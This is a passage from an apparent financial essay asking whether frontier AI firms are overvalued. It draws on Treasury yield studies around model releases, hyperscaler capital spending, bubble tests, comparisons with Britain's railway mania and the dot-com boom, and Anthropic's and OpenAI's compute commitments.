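A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor earns by buying the bond at today's price and holding it until the borrower repays. When the price rises, the yield falls. Under the simple growth rule for interest rates, yields should rise if investors expect AI to bring much faster growth. Yields on US government bonds, called Treasuries, are therefore a way to check those expectations without relying on any AI firm's profits.

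In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi looked at yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They added up the daily changes in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. They started before the release because some outsiders get early access. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025, so many periods overlap, and they used a regression to divide each day's change among the releases near it.

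Long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points, or 0.1 percentage points, at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted for about six weeks after it. To see whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. They also split the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The table shows how often chance alone would produce changes as large as the real ones, after a correction for testing many bonds at once:

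| Releases | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Yields fell mostly around releases that forecasters took as good news for AI progress. A stricter test, which keeps the release dates but shifts the yield data in time, gave weaker results, with a p-value of 8 percent for all releases over the shorter period. The pattern held when any single date was removed, but removing certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. With so few dates, unrelated events near one of them can affect the result. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and the first Claude on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

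The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered only 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found that yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points. Andrews and Farboodi didn't separate good news from bad, and inferred that new models had made investors expect slower growth, or think extinction and limitless abundance less likely. The newer results make that inference harder to believe, because it would mean investors become more pessimistic about growth when AI improves faster than forecasters expected.

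The size of the effect is another problem for that reading. If γ, the dislike of uneven consumption, is 2, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Thirty releases would then have lowered it by 1.47 points, most of an ordinary 2 percent growth rate. If the fall in yields instead came from extreme outcomes seeming less likely, the thirty releases would have cut their yearly probability by 2.93 points. Investors in 2022 would then have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.93 percent, which implies at least a 59 percent chance of extinction or limitless abundance within 30 years. Few bond traders can have thought these outcomes that likely before ChatGPT was released.

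Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500 around the same release dates. So even if the releases changed investors' expectations for the economy, they didn't consistently change what investors would pay for shares in the leading chip supplier.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth. The people who buy safe bonds might expect AI to make them poorer, as in Maresca's newer model. Or the gains from AI might go to wealthy households that save most of what they receive, as the economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed.

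Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that AI makes the US government a safer borrower, because tax revenue rises with the economy but most spending doesn't. Congress sets many budgets year by year, and pensions for people already retired rise with prices rather than wages. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, when slower productivity growth costs the government a dollar of revenue, its mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents. Faster growth likewise raises revenue by much more than mandatory spending, which leaves more money for bondholders.

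Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent, to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 70 basis points. In their data, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points over the fifteen days around a typical release. On their estimate, investors raising their growth forecasts by about 0.013 points per release, or 0.4 points over 30 releases, would explain this fall. A rise of that size is much easier to believe than a loss of 1.47 points.

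The 70 basis points are very uncertain, though, and the essay later gives 101 for the same case. It values the government's budget balances over the next 30 years at minus $12.5 trillion. The debt's whole value therefore comes from the years after 2055, and the essay sets their value so that the total matches today's market price. Congress could also give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. The Yale Budget Lab, a research center, has warned that AI could reduce revenue by shifting income from wages to capital, which the US generally taxes more lightly (Fortune, 2026).

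There is also some direct evidence against the theory. If traders had come to see the government as much safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. Corporate bond yields also fell, which a change in the government's finances wouldn't explain by itself.

### Open and closed models have opposite effects

Nearly all the releases in these studies were closed models, which customers can use but not download. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models released between late 2022 and 2025. Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. With both kinds together, the effect was close to zero.

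This is hard to explain if bond traders respond only to AI progress, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren found that neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the best model explained the difference, even though open models tend to be less capable. Many open models come from China, but Chinese and other open models had similar effects. Changes in the Metaculus forecasts didn't explain the difference either, although they mattered a lot in Andrews and Farboodi's sample.

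One possible reason is that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and these companies borrow to do it. Another is that closed models concentrate the gains among a few firms' shareholders, while people who buy safe bonds get little. In that case, bond traders would be responding to who keeps the profits, which investors in frontier firms also disagree about. Share prices only weakly support this idea. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

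The best-supported conclusion is that yields fell around closed releases. The rise after open releases is less certain, because Björkegren couldn't distinguish it from the general trend in several checks. Andrews and Farboodi also report that their findings hardly change when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open.

### Why the level of yields is hard to read

The level of yields is a separate clue. In May 2026, a 30-year inflation-protected Treasury yielded 2.7 percent a year, close to the 2.8 percent that Chow and colleagues calculated without transformative AI and far below the 5.9 percent in their baseline. Bond investors would accept a yield this low if they expected almost no AI-driven boom. But it can't show that they have dismissed the possibility, because anything that makes yields fall on good AI news could also hold down their level.

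A high yield would be ambiguous too. Long-term yields had reached multiyear highs by September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). Technology companies were selling huge amounts of bonds to pay for data centers, and lenders usually want higher yields to take on so much extra debt. A fund manager quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) said these bonds were competing directly with long-term Treasuries for buyers. MSCI thinks this effect has limits, because investors have begun to treat AI companies' bonds as riskier and so less like Treasuries.

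Yields can therefore rise because companies are borrowing to build AI, even if bond investors doubt that AI will speed up growth. That would still hurt frontier firms' shareholders, because the discount rate would rise without faster growth to offset it.

### What capital spending implies

Companies that build data centers have more riding on AI than most bond traders do. Wachter and Wachter collected the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

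| Year | Combined capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion |
| 2023 | $150 billion |
| 2024 | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $381 billion |
| 2026 (companies' and analysts' forecasts) | $755 billion |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion |

They then ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify this spending. They assume companies invest until the last dollar only just earns back its cost. In their model, the amount of equipment a company wants is proportional to its productivity.

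AI equipment lasts about four years, so a company has to replace a quarter of it every year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough for replacement, the companies owned $620 billion of equipment. Suppose their productivity then rises by a factor of m. In the first year they replace a quarter of the old equipment and expand the total to m times its former size. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger total:

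four years' spending = $620 billion × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

Spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, so the companies are behaving as if AI had made this part of the economy about 2.7 times as productive (m ≈ 2.7). In the model, this productivity gain adds about 5 percent to US output by 2030, far more than some economists' estimates based on the tasks AI can do.

Wachter and Wachter also report much larger gains, but these depend on a further assumption. They suppose that there is a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

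| Further jumps | Probability | Added output by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average gain is 26 percent. But Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent figure because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so only the first row follows from what the companies are spending. Their estimate of growth after 2030 comes from the stock market's dividend yield, so it can't be used to check whether shares are too expensive.

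The value of 2.7 for m also depends heavily on spending in 2027, which makes up 44 percent of the total. None of the five companies had published a formal forecast for that year. If they spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, m would be 2.4.

A more serious objection is that the companies could be wrong. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed, and the same calculation would have implied a productivity boom there too. Competition can also cause overbuilding even when each company's plan looks sensible. Suppose the market will support $1 trillion of data centers and each of five companies builds for a 40 percent share. Together they spend $2 trillion, and an economist who infers the market's size from that total concludes that it is twice as large as it really is. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this problem and calculate that even if each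 company expected to be the only survivor, which at most one of the five could be right about, its own spending would imply a productivity gain, ranging from 2.0 times at Amazon to 6.1 times at Oracle.

The spending also depends partly on frontier firms' valuations. The 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on large computing commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. To the extent that those two firms pay with money raised from investors, Amazon's spending reflects the same optimism that set the two firms' share prices.

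Even if the companies are right about AI, the frontier firms may not get the profits. The model's AI sector produces about $2.3 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That is large enough to include the $1.1 trillion of yearly revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic together need in ten years, but the model doesn't divide the sector's income among chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers.

### How to test for explosive prices

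Some statisticians look for bubbles in share prices alone. They start from an equation that relates each day's price to the day before:

y(t) = μ + δ × y(t−1) + error

Here y(t) is today's price, μ is a constant and the error is the effect of the day's news. If δ is 1, the price moves randomly, perhaps with a steady drift, and a high price doesn't rise faster than a low one. If δ is above 1, the expected gain increases with the price. With a δ of 1.01 and a μ of zero, investors expect a $100 share to gain $1 the next day and a $200 share to gain $2. At that rate the price multiplies by twelve in 250 trading days. A bubble sustained by hopes of resale has to grow this way.

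Profits can also grow this way. If a company's profits and share price both rise 10 percent a year, δ is about 1.0004 even without a bubble. The test can detect unusually fast growth, but because of the joint-test problem, it can't show whether profits or hopes of resale caused it.

A single test over many years can miss a bubble, because the crash offsets the earlier rise. Researchers therefore run the test many times over different periods. Some vary both the first and last day. Sarkar and Wells keep the first day fixed and add one day at a time. After n days they estimate δ and calculate n × (δ − 1). They date the start of a bubble to when this number rises above ln(n)/10 and stays there for two months. With 500 days of prices, δ must exceed about 1.0012. They date the end to when the number falls below a higher threshold, ln(n)/2, and stays there for a month.

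A test for explosive growth in share prices can give false alarms if it assumes constant volatility. Suppose a share usually moves by about 1 percent a day, and then for a few months by 4 percent. A lucky run of gains in those months may be larger than chance would produce at the old volatility, so the test would wrongly flag it as explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells set their thresholds to allow for changes in volatility. An older test without this allowance flagged 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies in 2022–2026, and 10 of 11 in 2018–2020. Their test flagged six in 2022–2026 and only Tesla in 2018–2020.

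### Which shares the test flags

The longest or strongest episodes that Sarkar and Wells found were:

| Company | Explosive period |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips | From September 2025 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025 |
| Micron, a maker of memory chips | From October 2025 |

The last three were still under way when the data ended in 2026. Broadcom and the software company Palantir had shorter episodes. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had no lasting one, and neither did the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026. The exact dates are somewhat uncertain, since one of the paper's own charts shows Nvidia's episode running from January to August 2024.

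The evidence for individual companies is also fairly weak. The test flags about one in ten shares whose prices follow a random walk, so among 12 companies it should flag about one by mistake. When Sarkar and Wells calculated 95 percent confidence intervals for δ, only Micron's lay entirely above 1.

Nvidia's later history shows why a flag does not prove overpricing. By November 2024, two months after its supposed collapse, the share had reached $147, up from $18 in January 2023. In March 2026 the company was worth about $4.5 trillion and had just earned $120 billion in a year, so profits turned out to justify much of the explosive rise.

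The test is a poor guide to timing even when the bubble is real. It dates the start of the internet bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the Nasdaq peaked. Even at its 2002 low, the index was above its April 1995 level, so someone who sold that month never had a chance to buy back at a lower price.

Wang and Chen want analysts to combine such tests with estimates of fundamental value, measures of investor enthusiasm and checks on whether capital spending pays for itself. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They consider the large listed suppliers fairly well supported by revenue and profits, but include highly valued private model developers among the bubble-like parts of the market. This is the most direct criticism of frontier firms in any of these studies, but it has the least new data behind it. The paper's empirical section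 is an "illustrative" design with a plan for collecting data, so the conclusion rests mainly on evidence gathered by others.

### What these methods could detect in a frontier firm's price

Suppose investors think the firm in the scenario table has a 4 percent chance of leading in superintelligence when the real chance is 1 percent, and so overvalue it by $0.6 trillion. Treasury yields wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they depend much more on how fast the economy grows than on which company wins. Data-center spending wouldn't either, since Amazon can rent its chips to whichever firm leads.

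A test for explosive prices might detect the overpricing if the optimism spread gradually and pushed the share price up faster and faster. But if investors were equally overoptimistic from the first day of trading, the company could stay overpriced by $0.6 trillion for years without δ ever rising above 1.

Bond yields and capital spending are more useful for detecting a mistake about AI as a whole. If the five large technology companies halved their spending plans for 2027 while frontier firms' valuations stayed the same, shareholders should worry, because those companies learn early how much computing power customers want. The five companies' spending had not fallen like this when Wachter and Wachter wrote in June 2026.

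All of these studies appeared before Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Because Sarkar and Wells require two months above the threshold, their method couldn't flag Anthropic before late January 2027. OpenAI is still private and has no daily share price to test.

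## Comparing AI with railways and the dot-com boom

Anthropic's shares have traded for less than three weeks, so investors who want a longer record often look at railways or the internet. These comparisons can support almost any conclusion unless the analyst first decides what to measure. British railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, while the best-known index of railway shares fell by nearly two-thirds. Investors had paid too much for the shares, even though people wanted railways.

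For a frontier firm's shareholders, the useful measures are the price compared with later profits, the investment compared with the revenue it produced, the share of that investment funded by debt, and who ended up with the gains. The choice of dates also matters. The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, but an investor who bought at the start of 1995 was still up 48 percent at the bottom.

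### Britain's railway mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830. By 1844 the established lines paid good dividends, interest rates were low, and investors rushed to fund more. Parliament had to approve each new line because companies needed the power to make landowners sell. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko recounts in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Britain had only about 2,400 miles in service in 1845.

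Railway investment peaked in 1847 at £43.9 million, or 7.3 percent of Britain's output that year. Share prices had peaked two years earlier, and fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849, according to Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012). Companies kept building after the fall because a finished line would earn at least a small return and an abandoned one would earn nothing. High spending on data centers in 2027 would likewise be weak evidence that technology companies still expected good returns.

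Odlyzko's figures for the industry show what went wrong:

| | 1845 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,441 | 6,621 |
| Total capital invested | £88.5 million | £245.8 million |
| Yearly revenue | £6.1 million | £12.7 million |
| Revenue per £100 of capital | £6.89 | £5.17 |

The new lines did much worse than this average. Their promoters had promised construction costs of about £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile, or £10 for every £100 invested. Costs were 50 to 100 percent higher, and revenue was mostly £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. That is £2.50 to £5 for every £100 invested, before paying for staff and coal, when government bonds paid about £3. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that had risen from £50 to £120 and were down to £20 by late 1849.

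Most of the money did not come from naive investors. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined the subscriber lists for new railway lines. Women and clergymen, the stereotypical victims, had pledged 1.2 percent of the capital, and merchants 30.7 percent.

Experienced investors may have made the subtler mistake of predicting railway dividends well for the next several years but missing what came after. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) compared the shares of established railways with those of banks, canals and other companies in each of 417 weeks. The railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but in none of them once Campbell allowed for dividend growth over the next several years. Between 1847 and 1850 the ten largest railways' receipts rose 44 percent, but their mileage rose 110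 percent, and they issued so many shares to pay for the new lines that dividends per share fell.

Campbell thinks investors could hardly have foreseen this, while Odlyzko argues that reliable figures already showed there would be too little traffic. Either way, good short-term forecasts did not protect shareholders. The same could happen to a buyer who correctly predicts Anthropic's revenue for 2027 and 2028 but not the competition and share sales of the 2030s.

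Many investors were also right about how large the railways would become. In 1845 both supporters and critics commonly expected a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles, and Britain reached about 20,000, but only around 1920. At a 4 percent discount rate, £100 of profit that arrives 70 years late is worth about £6.

In an earlier railway boom, in the mid-1830s, investors put about £70 million into lines such as London to Birmingham, and share prices soon collapsed. But the finished lines were so profitable that by 1844 investors who had kept their shares had earned more than they would have from government bonds. Odlyzko's *This time is different* (2010) treats this as a wildly speculative boom that succeeded. The technology and the country were the same as in the 1840s, so neither can explain why investors in the first boom gained and those in the second lost.

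### The internet and telecom boom

The Nasdaq index rose from 752 at the end of 1994 to 5,049 in March 2000, then fell to 1,114 in October 2002. It did not pass its old peak until 2015. Much of the physical investment went into fiber-optic cable. Executives at WorldCom, a large telecom company, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate and eightfold at the actual rate.

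Companies spent around $100 billion on long-distance fiber in the US. By one widely quoted estimate, they were using only about 3 percent of it in 2002. Some of the spare capacity was deliberate, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it. But with so much capacity for sale, prices collapsed, and WorldCom and its rival Global Crossing both went bankrupt in 2002. Later owners bought the cables cheaply and used them to carry video and cloud computing traffic.

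Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was a strong company that recovered from the crash, although it lost about $1 billion in its 2001 financial year. At its peak in March 2000 it was worth about $555 billion, 208 times its profit for the 2000 financial year. To justify that price, Cisco would have needed a yearly profit of $58 billion by 2010, by the method used earlier for Anthropic, with a 10 percent required return and a price of 25 times profit after ten years. It made $7.8 billion, nearly triple its 2000 profit but less than a seventh of the amount needed.

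With the same assumed 25 percent margin, Cisco's revenue had to grow 28 percent a year for a decade to justify its peak price, and Anthropic's has to grow 25 percent a year to justify a price of $1.5 trillion. Cisco's revenue had just grown 55 percent in a year, so 28 percent may have looked cautious, but growth averaged only 8 percent a year over the next decade. Anthropic is growing far faster than Cisco was, so it has more room to slow down, but it is also starting from a much larger revenue.

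Amazon did everything its early believers hoped for, and people who bought at the top still waited almost ten years to get their money back:

| | Cisco | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Highest closing price in the boom | $80 | $107 |
| Lowest closing price afterward | $9 | $6 |
| Fall | 89% | 94% |
| First close above the old peak | December 2025 | October 2009 |
| Growth in yearly revenue between the peaks | about 3 times | about 15 times |

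Investors who bought Amazon at its peak and held it until the end of 2024 made 41 times their money, or 16 percent a year. But in 1999 they would have had to pick Amazon from among many internet retailers. If they had split their money equally among ten such companies and the other nine had become worthless, they would have earned only 5.8 percent a year.

### How often a steep rise ends in a crash

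Famous crashes are a biased sample of investment booms. Fortune (2026) reported that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which coordinates the world's central banks, groups the AI boom with those in canals, railways in the 1840s and dot-coms. All three earlier booms ended in recession, which is partly why historians remember them. The list leaves out the profitable railway boom of the 1830s and the boom in US health-care shares, which more than doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by over 65 percent a year for three more years.

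To avoid this bias, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, set a rule in advance and collected every case that met it. Their 40 cases, mentioned earlier, are US industries whose shares at least doubled in two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. A crash means a fall of at least 40 percent within the next two years. The crash rate depends heavily on the size of the rise:

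| US industries | Share that crashed within two years |
|---|---|
| All industries at all times | 14% |
| After a rise of at least 50% | 20% |
| After a rise of at least 100% | 53% |
| After a rise of at least 150% | 80% |

Of 107 similar cases outside the US, 53 crashed. A doubling therefore greatly raises the risk of a crash, but a crash is still only about as likely as not.

It is also a poor guide to the average return. Over the two years after the doubling, the industries that crashed lost an average of 42 percent and the others gained 46 percent, so a buyer of all 40 would have roughly broken even. The wider market did no better over the same periods. Selling early was costly, because prices in the industries that crashed rose another 30 percent on average before peaking.

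Some warning signs helped to separate the two groups. Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, when companies had issued many new shares, when prices had risen faster and faster, and when young firms' shares had outperformed those of older firms. Sales growth did not help to separate the groups in the US data. Anthropic's fast growth is therefore not much evidence that its shares are safe, while its record share sale and OpenAI's repeated fundraising resemble the heavy share issuance before past crashes. Frontier firms have an ordinary reason to issue shares, since they need money for compute, but railway and telecom companies also needed money for construction.

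The 53 percent is only a rough guide for a frontier firm. With 40 independent cases, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, but these cases weren't all independent, since four came from the dot-com boom. The study also covers only industries with at least ten listed firms, and few listed companies make most of their money from frontier models. Its results apply better to chip makers than to Anthropic, which has no two-year price history.

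### Two ways a boom and bust could be rational

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have offered two explanations of how share prices could soar and collapse without investors being foolish. In 2006 they argued that uncertainty about growth raises a share's value. With a 10 percent discount rate, a share that will pay $10 next year is worth $200 if investors are sure that payouts will grow 5 percent a year. If growth is equally likely to be 2 or 8 percent, the share is worth $313, the average of $125 at the slower rate and $500 at the faster one. Average growth is the same, but the share is worth 56 percent more because fast growth adds more value than slow growth removes.

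When investors learn the true growth rate, the price has to move. In half of such cases, growth turns out to be 2 percent and the share falls 60 percent, which looks like a burst bubble. According to a summary of the evidence by the investment firm PWL Capital (2020), the uncertainty needed to justify the high prices of the dot-com years was close to what the actual swings in technology shares implied. Speculation also makes prices swing, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds that uncertainty justified the prices.

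This is a serious argument for high AI prices, since few companies have faced such a wide range of outcomes. But it works only if shareholders benefit from the good outcomes. If competition capped growth at 5 percent, the two possibilities would be 2 and 5 percent, and the share would be worth $163, less than with no uncertainty.

Their second argument, from *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009), is that a successful technology can lower the share prices of the companies that make it. While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hardly affect most people's wealth, and investors can diversify the risk away. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, a disappointment would hurt everyone at once, so investors demand a higher return. Suppose good news raises next year's expected payout per share from $10 to $12, but the required return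 also rises, from 10 to 12 percent. If payouts are expected to grow 5 percent a year, the share price falls from $200 to $171.

Pástor and Veronesi found signs of this in the US railroads of the 1850s and in the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq's beta, which measures how strongly its shares move with the whole market, doubled between 1997 and 2002. Pástor and Veronesi also point to hindsight bias. Researchers study the technologies that took over the economy, but investors at the time didn't know which ones would. No one in their model expects prices to fall, yet prices tend to fall in the cases that historians later call revolutions.

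Later research has weakened this second argument. *The Greatest Bubble in History* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) found little evidence for it in Britain's railway mania. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) reran the original model and found that prices fell only when the economy had to adopt the technology on one fixed date or never. Just before such a date, a little good news can turn adoption from unlikely to nearly certain, so the risk jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they like, good news brings adoption forward gradually, so the required return rises slowly and higher profits outweigh its effect on prices.

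Gutierrez and Ready also checked whether share prices fell while profits were still rising, which would suggest that the technology's own success caused the fall. Dot-com share prices and profits fell together. From late 2022 to December 2025, the share prices and profits of listed AI companies rose together, even though businesses were already adopting AI widely. If AI shares crash, disappointing profits are a more likely cause than the technology's own success.

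### How AI in late 2026 compares

The table applies the same measures to all three booms. AI investment is the forecast 2026 spending of the five large technology companies discussed earlier, compared with US output of about $32 trillion:

| | British railways, 1840s | Internet and telecom, 1995–2002 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 7.3% of a year's output in the peak year | US long-distance fiber: about 1% of a year's output in total | About 2.4% of a year's output |
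| Revenue | Doubled in five years | Cisco's grew 55% in its peak year | Anthropic's grew twelvefold in a year |
| Main funding | Individual shareholders | Shares and heavy borrowing | Cash flow and shares, with growing debt |
| Life of the equipment | Decades | Decades | Three or four years for chips |
| Fall in share prices | 64% | 78% (Nasdaq) | 32% (Anthropic, from its first trade to November 24) |

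The best evidence that AI companies differ from the dot-coms is their revenue. In August 2025, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion, *Sam Altman might be right* (Edwards, 2025) argued that nobody could compare the company to a tulip bulb. Anthropic has since had a quarter with an operating profit, which many dot-coms never managed. But the railways and Cisco also had real customers and profits, so revenue rules out only a bubble in companies without a real business.

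A failed AI boom would leave less behind than the telecom boom did, because chips lose their value quickly. Fiber could still carry traffic for decades after lying unused for five years, but a chip left idle that long would be nearly worthless for frontier work. Investors therefore have only a few years to earn back what they spend on chips. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) cites an estimate that about a third of AI investment goes into such short-lived equipment. The buildings and power connections last longer.

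Short-lived chips also have an advantage, because a glut would end sooner. Unused fiber held down prices for years, but if companies stopped buying chips, much of the excess would be obsolete by the end of the decade. Frontier firms rent most of their computing, so a glut could even help them, except where they have already committed to paying the old prices.

Companies raced each other in all three booms. In the 1830s, two, three or four companies sometimes planned rival railways between the same towns. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models AI firms as competing for a market in which the winner takes most of the revenue, and finds that they invest too much. A simple example with assumed numbers shows why. Five firms compete for profits worth $1 trillion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each firm's most profitable choice is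 to spend $160 billion, so together they spend $800 billion, four-fifths of the profits they are competing for.

The AI boom also depends on fewer companies. In August 2025, 2 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 made up almost 40 percent of its value. If those companies lost half their value and the rest didn't move, the index would fall about 20 percent. Most of them could survive a failed investment in AI because they have large profits from other businesses, which the telecom companies of 2000 lacked. But Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026) notes that debt now links them to suppliers and private lenders, so trouble at one could spread. The BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026) still rated the risks to the financial system as moderate, although share prices had risen far above what lenders' pricing implied.

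### Industrial and financial bubbles

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, distinguishes financial bubbles, which are simply harmful, from industrial bubbles, which can leave society with useful inventions. The theory, according to Harford (2025) in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, is that competitors copy good ideas so quickly that investors would rarely fund them without a mania. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Thornhill that "bubbles are great" because they direct capital into new technology.

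If this is right, society gains because shareholders overpay. That may be a good reason for a government to tolerate a boom, but not for an investor to buy the shares. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, has said both that AI will transform the economy and that "a lot of people will lose a lot of money". Thornhill thinks an industrial bubble and a financial bubble are probably happening together.

Historians also doubt that manias build the right things. William Quinn, co-author of a history of bubbles, told Harford that the railway mania left Britain with a badly designed network that still causes problems. Odlyzko (2016) cites Mark Casson's finding that the British system at its peak had 50 percent more track than it needed. A fair test of an industrial bubble would compare what it built with what more careful investors would have built, perhaps a few years later.

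Quinn does think it useful to distinguish bubbles that banks have stayed out of, as in the 1840s, because their collapse does limited damage. Whether that will be true of AI depends on who has lent the money, and shareholders would still lose money in a crash that spared the banks.

### Whether general AI has a precedent

Schmidt told Thornhill that the value of a company that reached general AI and then superintelligence would be "much larger than any other company in history". If he is right, Cisco and the railways are of little help in estimating what a frontier firm might be worth, because neither could ever have done most of the world's mental work.

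People made similar claims about earlier technologies, including an expert on bubbles, the journalist Charles Mackay. In 1841 he published *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds*, still the most famous book on financial manias. Four years later, at the height of the railway boom, he assured newspaper readers that railways were unlike the South Sea Bubble of 1720 because their "foundation is broad and secure". *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) describes him as one of the boom's most ardent supporters.

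Mackay's mistake doesn't show that every such claim is false. Critics had also dismissed the railways of the 1830s, and the investors who ignored them made money. Partly because of that success, people ignored better warnings in the 1840s. Odlyzko is unimpressed by comparisons between railways and AI, since people in the 1840s at least understood what a railway was supposed to do.

Investors in an unprecedented technology can still lose money in familiar ways. Competition, delays and the issue of too many shares all hurt railway investors, and they could hurt a frontier AI company's shareholders even if general AI arrived. But history provides no basis for estimating the probability or value of a lasting lead in superintelligence.

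In the earlier scenario table, $1.43 trillion of the firm's $2.13 trillion estimated value comes from general AI and superintelligence, for which there is no comparable past company. The other $0.70 trillion comes from disappointment and ordinary success, where the records of Cisco, Amazon and others are a fair guide. Since $0.70 trillion is less than half of the $1.5 trillion price, a buyer is, on those assumptions, paying mostly for the chance of general AI or superintelligence.

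## Whether the funding can last until the profits arrive

If buyers of frontier firms' shares are paying mostly for a chance of general AI, the firms have to stay in business until it arrives, and a firm that is right about the technology can still run out of money first. An analyst can test for this by listing the firm's cash, its promised payments and their due dates, then checking whether the cash would last if revenue arrived a year or two later than expected and the due dates stayed the same.

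### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to pay

Reports put Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion in October 2026 and $901 billion in November. Much of the difference seems to come from how people added up the contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion from the October prospectus. It also describes deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion, and $125.2 billion of rent on data centers that partners will run for Anthropic. If none of these overlap, they total $788 billion to $813 billion. Anthropic's amended filings gave a single total for purchases and leases, which was $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. New contracts may explain some of the increase.

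The due dates of Anthropic's compute commitments matter more than the total. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, slightly more than the company's annualized revenue of $68 billion. Anthropic expects to owe $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

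Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is conditional or comes with a right to terminate. But *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that the company owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses their computers. It pays only as they deliver the capacity, so a late data center would at least delay payment.

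At the end of June, Anthropic also held more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). In November it raised another $93.5 billion from its listing and $26 billion from business partners, before fees.

OpenAI's position is harder to check because it has no public accounts. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the company raised its projected compute spending through 2030 from $600 billion to $750 billion. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July investor presentation with a higher figure, $856 billion. The same presentation projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in.

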